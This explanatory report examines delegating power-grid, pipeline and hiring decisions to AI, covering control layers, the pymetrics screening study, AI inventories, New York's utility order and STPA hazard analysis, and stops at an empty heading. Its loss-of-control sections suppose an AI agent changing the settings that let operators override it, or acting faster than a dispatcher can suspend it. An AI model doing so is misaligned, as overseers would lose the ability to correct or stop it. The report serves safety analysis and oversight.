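# Delegating Power Grids, Pipelines and Hiring to AI Systems: How It Can Fail and What to Require First

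## How grids, pipelines and hiring work, and what delegation means

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person or a simpler automatic device made before. Companies that run electricity grids and pipelines do this with decisions about physical equipment, such as which power station should produce more or whether to stop a pump. Employers do it with decisions about job applicants, such as whether a recruiter ever opens an application. Simple automatic devices have handled part of this work for decades, particularly on the grid. Anyone weighing a proposal to delegate more of it needs to know what the people and the older devices do now, and how long each has to do it.

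### The electricity grid

A grid carries electricity from power stations to customers through high-voltage lines and stores very little of it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, gives two reasons why grids are hard to run. Generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it, and operators cannot direct alternating current with a valve, because it spreads over every available path, with more of it taking the paths that resist it least. To reduce the power on an overloaded line, operators usually have to change the output of generators, which may be far away.

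Frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Conventional generators on the same grid turn in step, at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. They slow down when customers use more power than the generators supply, and speed up when customers use less. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, compares an interconnected grid to one large machine, with frequency as its speed.

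Several layers of control hold that speed steady. Protective relays act fastest. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one spot and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a limit, typically within tens of milliseconds for a short circuit. A relay is a protection system, meaning a separate, simple device that disconnects equipment regardless of what the main controller commands. Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, act next. A governor admits more steam or water when frequency falls and less when it rises, and it acts within milliseconds to seconds, long before an operator could.

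Governors stop a fall in frequency, but a control-centre program called automatic generation control restores it to normal. The program gets its readings through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which control rooms use to monitor remote equipment and send it commands. Most SCADA systems collect readings every two to six seconds. NERC gives an example of the program's calculation. Suppose an area has arranged to import 300 megawatts (MW) but is importing 310, so it is 10 MW short. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, and the area's share of the correction would be to supply 5 MW less. Together these leave an error of 5 MW, so the program raises the area's generation by up to that amount, even though the frequency of the whole grid is already high. Nobody has to approve the calculation, though an operator monitors the error as it changes.

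Human dispatchers manage the grid over minutes and hours. They arrange reserves, switch power lines in and out of service, and in an emergency order power cut to blocks of customers. Planners look further ahead, from the next day's schedule to power lines that will take years to build.

Dispatch and planning must both meet the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important generator or line at any moment without overloading what remains. After a loss, operators must work out which failure would now be the worst and prepare for that one too. The policy that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described gave them at most 30 minutes to do this. A few areas prepare for two simultaneous losses, such as where two lines share the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both. The criterion makes dispatch harder to delegate than it looks, because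 dispatch must account for failures that have not happened. A set of generator outputs can be cheap, balanced and within every limit on the screen, yet leave the grid in a state where losing one line would start a cascade of failures.

### Why the fastest layer is already automatic

When a large power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power. For the first moments the shortfall comes out of the spinning mass of the remaining generators, which slow down as they give up energy. Engineers describe this store, the grid's inertia, with a constant H: the number of seconds for which a generator could supply its full rated output from its rotation alone. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, put H at 2 to 7 seconds for typical power plants. The initial rate at which frequency falls is then

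df/dt = f0 × (lost power / system capacity) / (2H)

where f0 is the normal frequency and system capacity is the combined rating of the generators still running. The 2 is there because the energy in a spinning mass goes with the square of its speed, so taking out 1% of the energy slows the machine by only half a per cent.

If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 5% of its power, its frequency falls at 50 × 0.05 / 8, or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 3 seconds, and continental European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at that level.

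Denholm and colleagues model a similar case in more detail, in which a grid of 30 identical 1,000 MW generators loses one. Frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, as the formula also gives, and within about 2 seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, the point at which most US grids begin to cut customers off. Electric motors delay this by another 0.4 seconds, through their own inertia and because they draw less power as they slow. If the loss doubles to 2,000 MW, frequency reaches 59.5 Hz in about 1 second. With governors added to the 1,000 MW case, the generators begin to raise their output after a little over half a second and stop the fall at about 3 seconds, just above 59.6 Hz.

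Real disturbances roughly match the formula. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that in recent serious events on the continental grid, an imbalance of 20% came with a frequency change of 0.5 to 1 Hz per second. The formula gives that range when H is between 5 and 10 seconds, so the textbook value of 4 somewhat overstates how fast the frequency fell. The formula leaves out the response of customers' motors, which presumably explains part of the gap.

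A grid's inertia depends on which generators are running. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not supply inertia automatically, so frequency can fall faster when they displace conventional plants. ENTSO-E's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025) describes how automatic reserves and falling demand slow the drop in the Nordic grid. Electronics can also respond much faster than steam valves. In Texas, some large industrial customers are paid to let a device disconnect them about half a second after frequency falls to 59.7 Hz.

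No dispatcher can read an alarm, work out its cause and act on it in two seconds, so engineers long ago gave decisions this fast to simple devices. AI does not change the reason for that choice. Most of the decisions that people still make, and that an organisation might now hand over to AI, are made over minutes or hours.

### Pipelines

Pumps push liquids through a pipeline and compressors push gas. Valves isolate one section from the next, and tanks store product until it can be moved. Pressure is the main constraint. Each section has a limit above which the pipe could burst, and pumping harder raises pressure as well as flow. The order of actions also matters, because shutting a valve on moving oil sends a pressure wave back up the line. Controllers therefore normally slow the pumps first. Relief valves and pressure switches are the protection system if a person or program makes a mistake.

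Leak detection is less certain than pressure control. The usual method compares how much enters the line with how much leaves it, allowing for changes in the amount inside. This reveals a rupture quickly, but a small leak can go undetected for a long time because the loss is within the meters' margin of error. Starting or stopping a pump can also produce readings that resemble a leak, so someone has to judge whether there is one.

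A pipeline controller sits at a SCADA screen and may be watching equipment hundreds of kilometres away. In the United States, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), a rule from the federal pipeline safety regulator, required companies to define what controllers are responsible for and give them the information and training to do it. The regulator's later guidance, PHMSA's *Control Room Management FAQs* (2018), also counts as a controller someone who monitors the SCADA system from a control room but tells a field technician to move the valve. Authority lies with whoever makes the decision, even if someone else carries it out, and the same reasoning applies to software whose recommendations people routinely carry out.

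eCFR's *Control room management*, the rule for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, already covers much of what a company would need to settle before giving AI the controller's job. The company must define the controller's authority in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and name who else may direct or override the controller's actions. Every month it must identify safety readings that have dropped out of the system, alarms that staff have suppressed, and manually entered values left in place for longer than the work required. Every year it must test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually and check that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to the alarms they receive.

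### Hiring

Employers usually hire in stages. Sourcing tells possible candidates about a vacancy. Screening compares applications with the job's requirements, and assessment adds tests, games or recorded answers. The employer then interviews the remaining candidates and makes an offer. Software can be used at any stage, but it has the most influence early on, when employers reject the most people and spend the least time on each.

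*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) traced one such process through 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. A single vendor, pymetrics, scored all of them between late 2018 and the end of 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. It therefore delegated more than the sorting, since nobody at the company had to write down what a good candidate was.

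The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 became "do not recommend", and 41.8% of applications received that label. The label was formally advice, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, and a recruiter spending five minutes on each would need about 200 hours to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection in hiring on this scale. The rejection thus comes from a threshold in the vendor's software rather than from a hiring manager. Some clients instead saw red, yellow and green labels, and others saw five bands, which left the employer to decide which ratings were too low.

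### Fixed rules, trained models and agents

"AI" covers systems that fail in quite different ways. Energy companies have used AI for decades, beginning with expert systems, which apply rules that specialists wrote (Kroposki, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). The useful distinctions for delegation are in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves.

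Fixed-rule automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. Examples include an under-frequency relay and the logic that stops a pump when pressure passes a limit. An engineer can read the rule, test it around its threshold and know what it will do. The rule may be a bad one, but its behaviour stays the same until someone changes the rule.

A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. The pymetrics classifier is a trained model, as is a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from weather and past consumption. Such a model can pick up patterns that nobody could write out as rules, but its owner may struggle to explain a particular output, and its accuracy can decline as conditions diverge from those in its training data. It can still give the same output every time it receives the same input. Bommasani and colleagues could re-run the hiring models on applicants who had never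 applied for a given job because the same game results always produced the same score.

Language models, which take and produce ordinary text, often give different outputs for the same input because their engineers usually build in some randomness. An AI agent plans and takes actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. An agent asked to cut pumping costs might look up electricity prices, run a simulation of the line and write new pump settings, choosing each step as it went. This makes an agent harder to test than a relay, which a tester can try at its limit in an afternoon, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps the agent might take.

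In December 2025, CISA described common practice as using predictive models close to the equipment, typically in local controllers, SCADA systems and maintenance planning. Language models typically ran in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant, but no technical barrier confines an agent to that network.

### Four levels of authority

How much an AI is allowed to do is separate from what kind of AI it is. It may be allowed to advise, act after approval, act while a person watches, or act alone. The table below gives illustrative examples, and fixed-rule devices already do the work described in several of the grid and pipeline cells.

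| Authority level | Grid | Pipeline | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggests how much reserve to hold tonight | Flags a possible leak for the controller to judge | Shows a score beside an application that a recruiter reads anyway |
| Act after approval | Drafts new power-station outputs and sends them once a dispatcher accepts | Drafts a pump schedule and runs it once the controller accepts | Drafts a list of rejections and sends them once a recruiter signs off |
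| Act while a person watches | Adjusts outputs every few seconds while a dispatcher can suspend it | Trims pump speeds while the controller can take over | Sends rejections as it scores while a recruiter can reverse them |
| Act alone | Disconnects customers when frequency falls too low | Stops pumps and closes valves on a leak signal, with nobody consulted | Rejects everyone below a cut-off, with nobody looking |

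ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes decision support at the first level. The models give operators real-time insights and recommendations, and the operators make the decisions.

The level of delegation in the contract may differ from the level in practice. A quick test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the system really only advises or needs approval, no action follows. If the action goes ahead anyway, the system is acting either under supervision or alone. By that test the pymetrics recommendation was close to acting alone, since an applicant whom nobody looked at stayed rejected. Volume seems to make much of the difference. Where there are fewer applications, recruiters still use their own judgement. They short-list between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom an algorithm ranks in the bottom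 half, according to earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

Too little time can make supervision nominal in the same way. A dispatcher watching a process that finishes in two seconds can learn from it afterwards but cannot intervene. To supervise in practice, a person needs enough time for each decision and some information besides the system's own output.

### Failure and loss of control

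In this report, a failure is a wrong or harmful result from a system that people can still correct or switch off. For example, a demand forecast is too low, and the dispatcher notices and calls up reserves. Or a screening model rejects qualified nurses, and the hospital finds out and withdraws it. Failures can do serious damage, and some kill people, but the organisation can still act to prevent the next one.

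Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or withdraw the system in time. The system's own actions can cause this, for example if an agent changes the settings that would let an operator override it. Dependence on the system can also cause it, even if the system never misbehaves. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. A control room's dispatchers might not have balanced the grid by hand for five years, or an employer that has let its recruiters go might receive 2,404 applications for one post. Both could still switch the AI off, but neither would have a usable fallback, the non-AI way of running the process to which operations return when the AI is off.

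A fast system can still be under human control. A relay trips before anyone can object, but engineers chose its threshold, know the one thing it can do, and can reset or remove it. But an AI controller with the same speed and a wide choice of actions could do a good deal of harm before anyone managed to withdraw it.

Grids, pipelines and hiring belong in one discussion because decisions in all three are consequential and affect many people who have little chance to opt out. An estimated 50 million people lived in the area affected by the 2003 blackout, and none of them had chosen the control room. People who live beside a pipeline do not choose its leak detection. An applicant can refuse to play the assessment games but will probably lose the chance at the job, and the next employer may use the same model. Of the pymetrics models, 42 screened applicants for more than one company, and the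 vendor reused an applicant's stored results for 330 days.

Grids, pipelines and hiring differ most in how much time there is to correct an error. Trouble on a grid can spread across a region within seconds or minutes. Pipeline operators usually have minutes to respond, though not during a pressure surge. A wrong command to a grid or pipeline can wreck equipment or injure people. A hiring system does no physical damage, and an employer can in principle reopen a rejection the following week.

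Some errors also take much longer to detect than others. A power shortage lowers the grid's frequency immediately, and a large leak soon lowers the pressure in a pipeline. A wrong rejection leaves almost no evidence, because the applicant never does the job and the employer has no performance record to compare with the score. The applicant rarely learns the score either. The error may become visible only when someone counts outcomes across thousands of applications, and by then other people have the jobs.

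## Finding out what AI already decides

Organisations often delegate decisions to AI without anyone choosing to. For example, a software update adds a language model to the maintenance system, or recruiters gradually stop opening the applications at the bottom of a ranked list. Before deciding what else to hand over, an organisation needs to list the AI systems it already runs and record how much authority each one has in practice.

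### Making the inventory

A questionnaire asking each department where it uses AI will miss many uses, because staff may not know that a familiar product now contains a trained model. It works better to start by listing decisions, such as those that dispatchers or controllers make during a shift, or, in hiring, every point at which an applicant can drop out. The next step is to find out what the person consults before making each decision and trace that information back to the software that produced it.

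Each system found this way gets an entry recording what it reads, what it can change, its authority level, and what happens if nobody intervenes.

The entry should include inputs because a wrong one can cause errors several steps later. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data entering the program that dispatches power stations. Its rule-based checks were slow, and some of the errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A demand forecast is not connected to any generator, but if it feeds a program that is, a bad forecast will still change the generators' output. The inventory therefore has to record the next device or program that receives each output, as well as the next person.

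An organisation can find out what a system can change by checking the permissions on its account, because the manual describes only what the designers intended. In a 2026 survey of 2,317 security professionals at 1,889 organisations, conducted by the security firm Netwrix and reported by the trade publication Utility Dive, about three-quarters of the organisations did not fully oversee what their AI tools' accounts were doing, although 41% said they let AI agents reach sensitive data and perform vital tasks. 72% either had accounts with excessive permissions or were unsure what their accounts could do. Netwrix works in identity security, so it benefits from alarming figures, and the survey covered 60 industries rather than utilities alone. Even so, many organisations would evidently struggle to complete this part of the inventory.

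The default matters most, because it shows the real authority level. The entries below are illustrative.

| System | Reads | Can change | If nobody intervenes | Level in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast that feeds a dispatch program | Weather, past consumption | Generator outputs, through the dispatch program | Generators follow the forecast | Act while a person watches |
| Pipeline leak detector | Flow and pressure readings | Nothing, unless someone has connected its alarm to the shutdown logic | The pumps keep running | Advise |
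| Model that looks for trees near power lines | Drone photographs | The list of places a crew will visit | No crew visits the places it passed as clear | Act alone, for those places |
| Applicant scoring | Test results | The label on an application | Low scorers stay rejected | Act alone, for low scorers |

A supplier could fairly describe all four systems as advisory, but only the leak detector stays advisory when the people around it are busy. Connecting one cable could change even its entry from "advise" to "act alone".

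### When nobody reviews what the system turns down

People check what a system shows them far more often than what it leaves out. A recruiter who interviews only the applicants that software recommends never considers the rest, but may reasonably feel in charge because they use their own judgement and turn down most of the people they interview.

Based on the pymetrics figures, about 1,000 applications for an average position would carry the label "do not recommend". Suppose 5% of those applicants, or 50 people, would have done the job well. Recruiters who read none of the rejected applications would have no reason to doubt the software, but if they read 20 chosen at random, they could expect to find one of the 50.

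Tree inspection works the same way. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data to improve how it manages vegetation, according to Utility Dive. If staff look only at the places such a model flags, the model alone decides that everywhere else is safe. That would delegate an important decision, since overgrown trees touching power lines helped start the 2003 blackout, but people may not notice because the tool appears only to sort photos.

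A subtler case could arise in the control room. ERCOT limits how many studies it runs in real time because calculating a dispatch that would survive the loss of a line or generator takes so much computing. It suggests that machine learning could speed up the work and allow a broader range of studies. A model could, for example, choose which failures to study in full. Dispatchers would then see careful results, but only for the failures the model chose.

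An organization can determine from its logs whether this is happening by counting how many of the cases the system turned down last quarter were opened by a person, and how many of those the person reversed. The number of reversals means little by itself, since it could be zero because the system is excellent or because nobody looked. If nobody opened any, the inventory should record the system as acting alone on the cases it turns down, even if the contract describes it differently.

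### New York's order to utilities

Regulators have begun to ask for inventories too. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water companies use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). It ordered the companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and to disclose the policies and procedures that govern them. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance.

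Each company must identify the kind of model it uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and must report again twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings were due in 60 days, or by 16 November if the period ran from the day of the vote. National Grid, one of the larger companies, said it would supply its inventory.

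The commission's first reason was that AI can go wrong in several ways, including invented output, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and what it called "functional brittleness". Its second was that regulators knew of particular uses, but the "actual extent and scope" across the state's utilities was unclear to them, Utility Dive reported. The second seems the stronger reason to start with an inventory, because a regulator cannot tell which of those dangers matter until it knows what the systems are connected to.

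The order defines an AI system as a machine-based one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives that people set. Read literally, that covers automatic generation control, which has adjusted power stations by formula for decades. Utilities will have to decide whether to list such programs, so two companies with the same equipment could file inventories of very different lengths. The requirements reported so far also omit the most useful details. A company could list "outage prediction, machine learning" without disclosing whether a person reviews the prediction before the company sends crews.

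Self-reporting has a poor record in New York. Under a 2024 policy, state agencies report their AI uses to a central technology office, but New York Focus found that several high-profile AI programs were missing from the published inventory. The commission can at least check utilities' filings against what they have already told the press, and an internal auditor can check self-reports against purchase records and network accounts.

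### What grid operators use AI for

Most of the grid uses that companies have disclosed are advisory. ERCOT listed two tools in service in August 2025. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large customers that can vary their demand. Both update hourly and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. A third tool, meant to catch the pricing errors described above, was still in development.

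ERCOT's list of possible uses goes much further, and includes language models that would read SCADA data during an emergency and recommend actions such as disconnecting customers. A reader who skims the white paper could easily mistake this for current practice, so an inventory needs to list possible and current uses separately. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI research programme that began in November 2025, should also be listed under possible uses until an operator puts something from it into a control room.

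Utilities in New York also use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspection, mapping and finding faulty equipment early. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in the operation and control of networks. Its report, finished in 2024, considers how AI could help operators who face too much data and too many demands on their attention. Overload is a reason to give operators better advice, but it also makes them less able to question that advice.

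Advice can still have large consequences. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief said that a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. National Grid is working with GridCARE, whose software searches a vast number of operating scenarios for spare capacity on the network, so that large customers can connect in as little as six to 12 months instead of several years. Planners have plenty of time to check the software's answer, but an error would be expensive to undo once a factory has been built based on it.

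Some disclosed uses go beyond advice. Santee Cooper plans to have generative AI write first drafts, which leaves approval with staff. It also plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". The utility told Utility Dive that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management, but declined to say which processes it would automate. Those could be anything from invoices to power purchases, so readers can learn almost nothing from the announcement about how much authority the utility is delegating.

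Emerald AI's software comes closer to physical control. A utility sends it a request to reduce demand, and the software works out how a data centre can comply, for instance by pausing some computing jobs or moving them to another site. In a British test, it cut a data centre's AI load by more than a third in under a minute. The company's head of product says the software does not directly control the utility or the data centre, and stays within limits both have agreed in advance. But it acts so fast that people presumably set the limits and watch, rather than approve each step. People compiling an inventory would list it as acting while a person watches, and would need to find out how much of it is a trained model and how much is fixed rules.

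It is still unsettled who should have authority when this same technology is used. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing a trial with Emerald AI, insists on full control of the breaker that connects the data centre, at least for customers who want a faster connection. Data centres are reluctant to give up that control because a sudden power cut could damage their hardware. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, points out that suddenly disconnecting a very large data centre would also cause problems for the grid.

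### What is known about pipelines

Pipeline companies have disclosed much less. A trained model could learn to distinguish a small leak from the disturbance caused by starting a pump, or find a pumping schedule that meets delivery dates and uses electricity when it is cheap. CISA's account of common practice, in which local controllers and SCADA systems use predictive models, would fit a pipeline as well as a grid. But none of the companies named above has described a trained model that sets pump speeds or closes valves by itself.

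This gap in the public record doesn't mean that nobody does it. The New York order covers gas utilities, whose filings could fill part of the gap, but it doesn't cover long-distance oil lines. For now, someone judging a particular pipeline has to look at the equipment. They mainly need to find out whether the scheduling program displays a plan or writes the settings directly into SCADA, and whether the leak detector sends its alarm to the controller, the shutdown logic or both.

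Suppressed alarms should have a separate entry. If a model ranks alarms or hides those it classifies as false, controllers may never see the hidden ones. US rules require operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines to identify suppressed alarms every month, and that review would be a good time to check whether a model has started suppressing them.

### How many employers use AI to hire

Estimates for hiring vary widely depending on what the survey counts. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that more than 90% used recruitment software to initially filter or rank applicants. Much of this software applied fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone with an employment gap of more than six months.

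SHRM, the American association for human resources managers, asked specifically about AI in its 2025 *Talent Trends* survey and found that 43% of organisations used it for some personnel task, up from 26% a year earlier. About half of those used it in recruiting. Of the recruiting users, 44% used it to screen CVs, and a larger share used it to write job advertisements. Multiplying the shares suggests that roughly one organisation in ten was screening CVs with what it regarded as AI.

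So the answer is either nearly all employers or about a tenth of them, and both figures could be right for their date. Whether the software applies a fixed rule or a trained model matters little to applicants, since a rule that nobody reviews rejects them just as finally. It matters more to the employer, who can read the rule. The surveys also count employers rather than applicants, so a company that receives a million applications counts the same as one that receives 50. The share of applicants screened by software could therefore be well above the share of employers who use it. The vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied scored about 27,000 applications per employer.

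An employer also should not rely on its own answer to such a survey, because its recruitment agency may screen candidates with software the employer has never seen, and a job site may decide who sees the advertisement. The inventory should include both, since the employer has delegated those decisions even if it did not buy the tools.

### Whether AI will soon be in control

In 2024 the US Energy Department assessed AI in critical energy infrastructure and judged that autonomous control of critical energy systems was unlikely in the near term. For the grid's main controls, the disclosed uses of AI still fit that judgement. The AI tools in use at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, make forecasts, and the AI controllers that researchers have built to run whole grids are still experimental.

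Outside the control room, though, utilities now buy AI agents as well as forecasts, and software can reduce a data centre's demand within a minute of a request. Jeremy Renshaw, who directs EPRI's work on AI, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI as recently as five years ago are now using it in innovative projects. These are signs of delegation where a mistake affects one customer or one office process, so they are weak evidence about whether AI will be dispatching power stations in 2030.

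*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a general reason to expect slow change. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as organisations can change their habits and rules. Adoption is slower still in safety-critical work, because an impressive test result does not show that a system will be reliable in use. The paper gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which did well in its developer's evaluation but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

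ERCOT has been slow to adopt AI, partly because engineers cannot see how a model reached its answer. Much of ERCOT's data is also incomplete or scattered between departments, few of its staff have training in machine learning, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in a May 2026 opinion article for Utility Dive that many utilities still run decades-old control systems that cannot handle the data modern analysis needs, and that employees used to manual control sometimes distrust a machine's recommendations. A more capable model would not remove most of these obstacles.

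But the sepsis tool also counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, because hospitals were already using it when outside researchers discovered how poor it was. Caution in a safety-critical field evidently depends on someone being able to see the failures.

Others expect cost and competition to push people out. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, organisations that keep people in their decisions will be outcompeted by those that do not. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, and dependence on AI makes each one harder to reverse, so people could lose control of society without anyone choosing that result. Despite the obstacles he lists, Burri also expects AI in the energy industry to move from prediction towards coordinating equipment by itself.

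The disagreement depends largely on how strong competition is in a given industry and how soon errors become visible. A grid operator such as ERCOT has no competitor running the same grid, and a serious mistake blacks out a city and leads to an inquiry. Both facts favour the slow view. An employer with thousands of applications saves money immediately by letting software reject people, and almost never hears about the good candidates it lost. The fast view has already largely come true in hiring, with models much simpler than today's. Pipelines are probably closer to the grid for errors that could cause a rupture, and closer to hiring for small leaks that meters don't detect.

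Rules may not keep up in either case. The third report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, found in November 2026 that AI had outpaced both expectations and governance, according to the summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. New York's regulators were already behind when they ordered an inventory of systems that utilities had installed.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that a misconfigured AI system will bring down vital national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It argues that modern models are so opaque that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change in configuration. Its hypothetical example is a predictive model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and unnecessarily cuts off whole regions. The announcement gives no probability, no count of past incidents and no explanation of how Gartner's analysts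 arrived at the date, though it refers clients to a fuller report.

The mechanism is plausible, and a mistaken setting is more likely to cause trouble than an AI acting against its operators. But Gartner's example assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. In North America, governors and automatic generation control do most of that by fixed rules, and ERCOT's disclosed models supply forecasts. An operator would have to connect such a model to the equipment that disconnects customers, or to a program that commands it, before Gartner's example could happen. An inventory that traces each model's output to its final use would find that connection. Gartner's forecast will be hard to judge in 2028 because Gartner did not define how much of a country's infrastructure has to stop, or for how long.

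## Working out how delegated control could fail

An inventory shows what an AI system can change and what happens if nobody steps in. The next step is to work out how the system's actions could do harm, preferably before it has the authority to take them. Engineers call a structured search for these possible harms a hazard analysis.

Older methods examine how each part of a system might break. That suits pumps and valves, but software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals. The software treated these as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors would do this, but nobody had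 put it in the software's requirements.

The handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if nothing has broken. It suits decisions about delegation because analysts can use it to examine a dispatcher's commands and a program's in the same way.

### The steps of STPA

The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Losses include deaths, blackouts and a qualified person's missed chance at a job, so the method also works for hiring.

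A hazard is a state of the system that the organisation can control and that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A power line carrying more than its limit is a hazard, but a heatwave is not, because the organisation cannot control it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "sensor failure", because naming a cause this early discourages people from looking for others. The organisation then restates each hazard as a constraint on the whole system, such as a requirement that lines stay within their limits.

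The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what, with commands running down the page and information coming back up. Every controller, whether a person or a program, relies on a model of the process it controls, and that model can be wrong. The drawing alone may expose a flaw, such as a supervisor who can stop a process but receives no information about it.

Each command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways:

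- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it does harm, or gives it too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or holds it too long.

For each command a controller can give, the analyst writes down the circumstances that would make it unsafe, then reverses that statement to get a constraint on the controller. The last step is to work out why the controller might give an unsafe command and why a correct command might have no effect.

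### An AI that may disconnect customers

Suppose a storm has taken out a high-voltage line, and a neighbouring line is now carrying more power than it can handle for long, so it heats up and sags. An AI reads the flow on each line and is allowed to open the breakers that supply blocks of customers. A dispatcher watches and can suspend the AI. Relays that respond to low frequency stay in place as the protection system.

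The losses to avoid are injuries, a regional blackout, damaged equipment and needless power cuts. Two hazards account for most of the ways these losses could occur. A line may stay overloaded for longer than its rating allows, or customers may be without power that the grid could supply. In the control structure, the dispatcher sets the AI's limits and can suspend it, and the AI commands the breakers. Meters send readings of the flow on each line to both the dispatcher and the AI.

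| Unsafe action | Circumstances | Hazard | Constraint on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A line is overloaded, nothing else will relieve it in time, and the AI disconnects nobody | Overload | Must disconnect enough customers to bring the line within its limit |
| Given wrongly | Every line is within its limit, and the AI disconnects customers | Needless power cut | Must not disconnect anyone when no line needs relief |
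| Given in the wrong place | A line is overloaded, and the AI disconnects customers at the end the power comes from | Worse overload | Must disconnect customers only where this lowers the flow on the overloaded line |
| Mistimed | The AI acts after the line has tripped and its power has moved to other lines | Overload elsewhere | Must act early enough to leave time for a second attempt |
| Stopped too soon | The AI reconnects customers before the line can carry their load | Overload returns | Must not reconnect customers until the line has room for them |
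| Held too long | The AI keeps customers disconnected after the line has recovered | Needless power cut | Must reconnect them, or alert the dispatcher, within a set time |

A test that checks only how many megawatts the AI disconnected would not show whether it disconnected customers in the wrong place. Customers near the power stations use power that never crosses the overloaded line. If the AI cuts them off, some of that power flows down the line instead and adds to the overload.

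Working backwards from the table reveals causes that inspecting the AI alone would miss. For example, the AI may correctly order a breaker to open, but the breaker sticks. If nothing reports the breaker's position, the AI will count those customers as disconnected and do no more. The remedy is to add a signal that reports the breaker's position, because a better model would still lack that information.

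Leveson and Thomas advise keeping an entry even if the relays are expected to catch the problem, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguards may fail too.

The dispatcher's power to suspend the AI needs the same analysis. Suspending it halfway through could leave customers disconnected with nobody assigned to reconnect them, and suspending it too late achieves nothing. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. If the AI finishes its disconnections in ten seconds and the control-room display updates every six, the dispatcher may see only one update before the AI has finished. If an order to suspend can never arrive in time, the dispatcher has already lost control of the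 AI.

The diagram should also show who can reduce the AI's authority. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses its own coding agent. The public documents used in the analysis identify someone with the authority to widen the agent's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it, though someone inside the companies may have that authority. A utility can check its own documents for the same gap in an afternoon.

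### A pump controller and a screening tool

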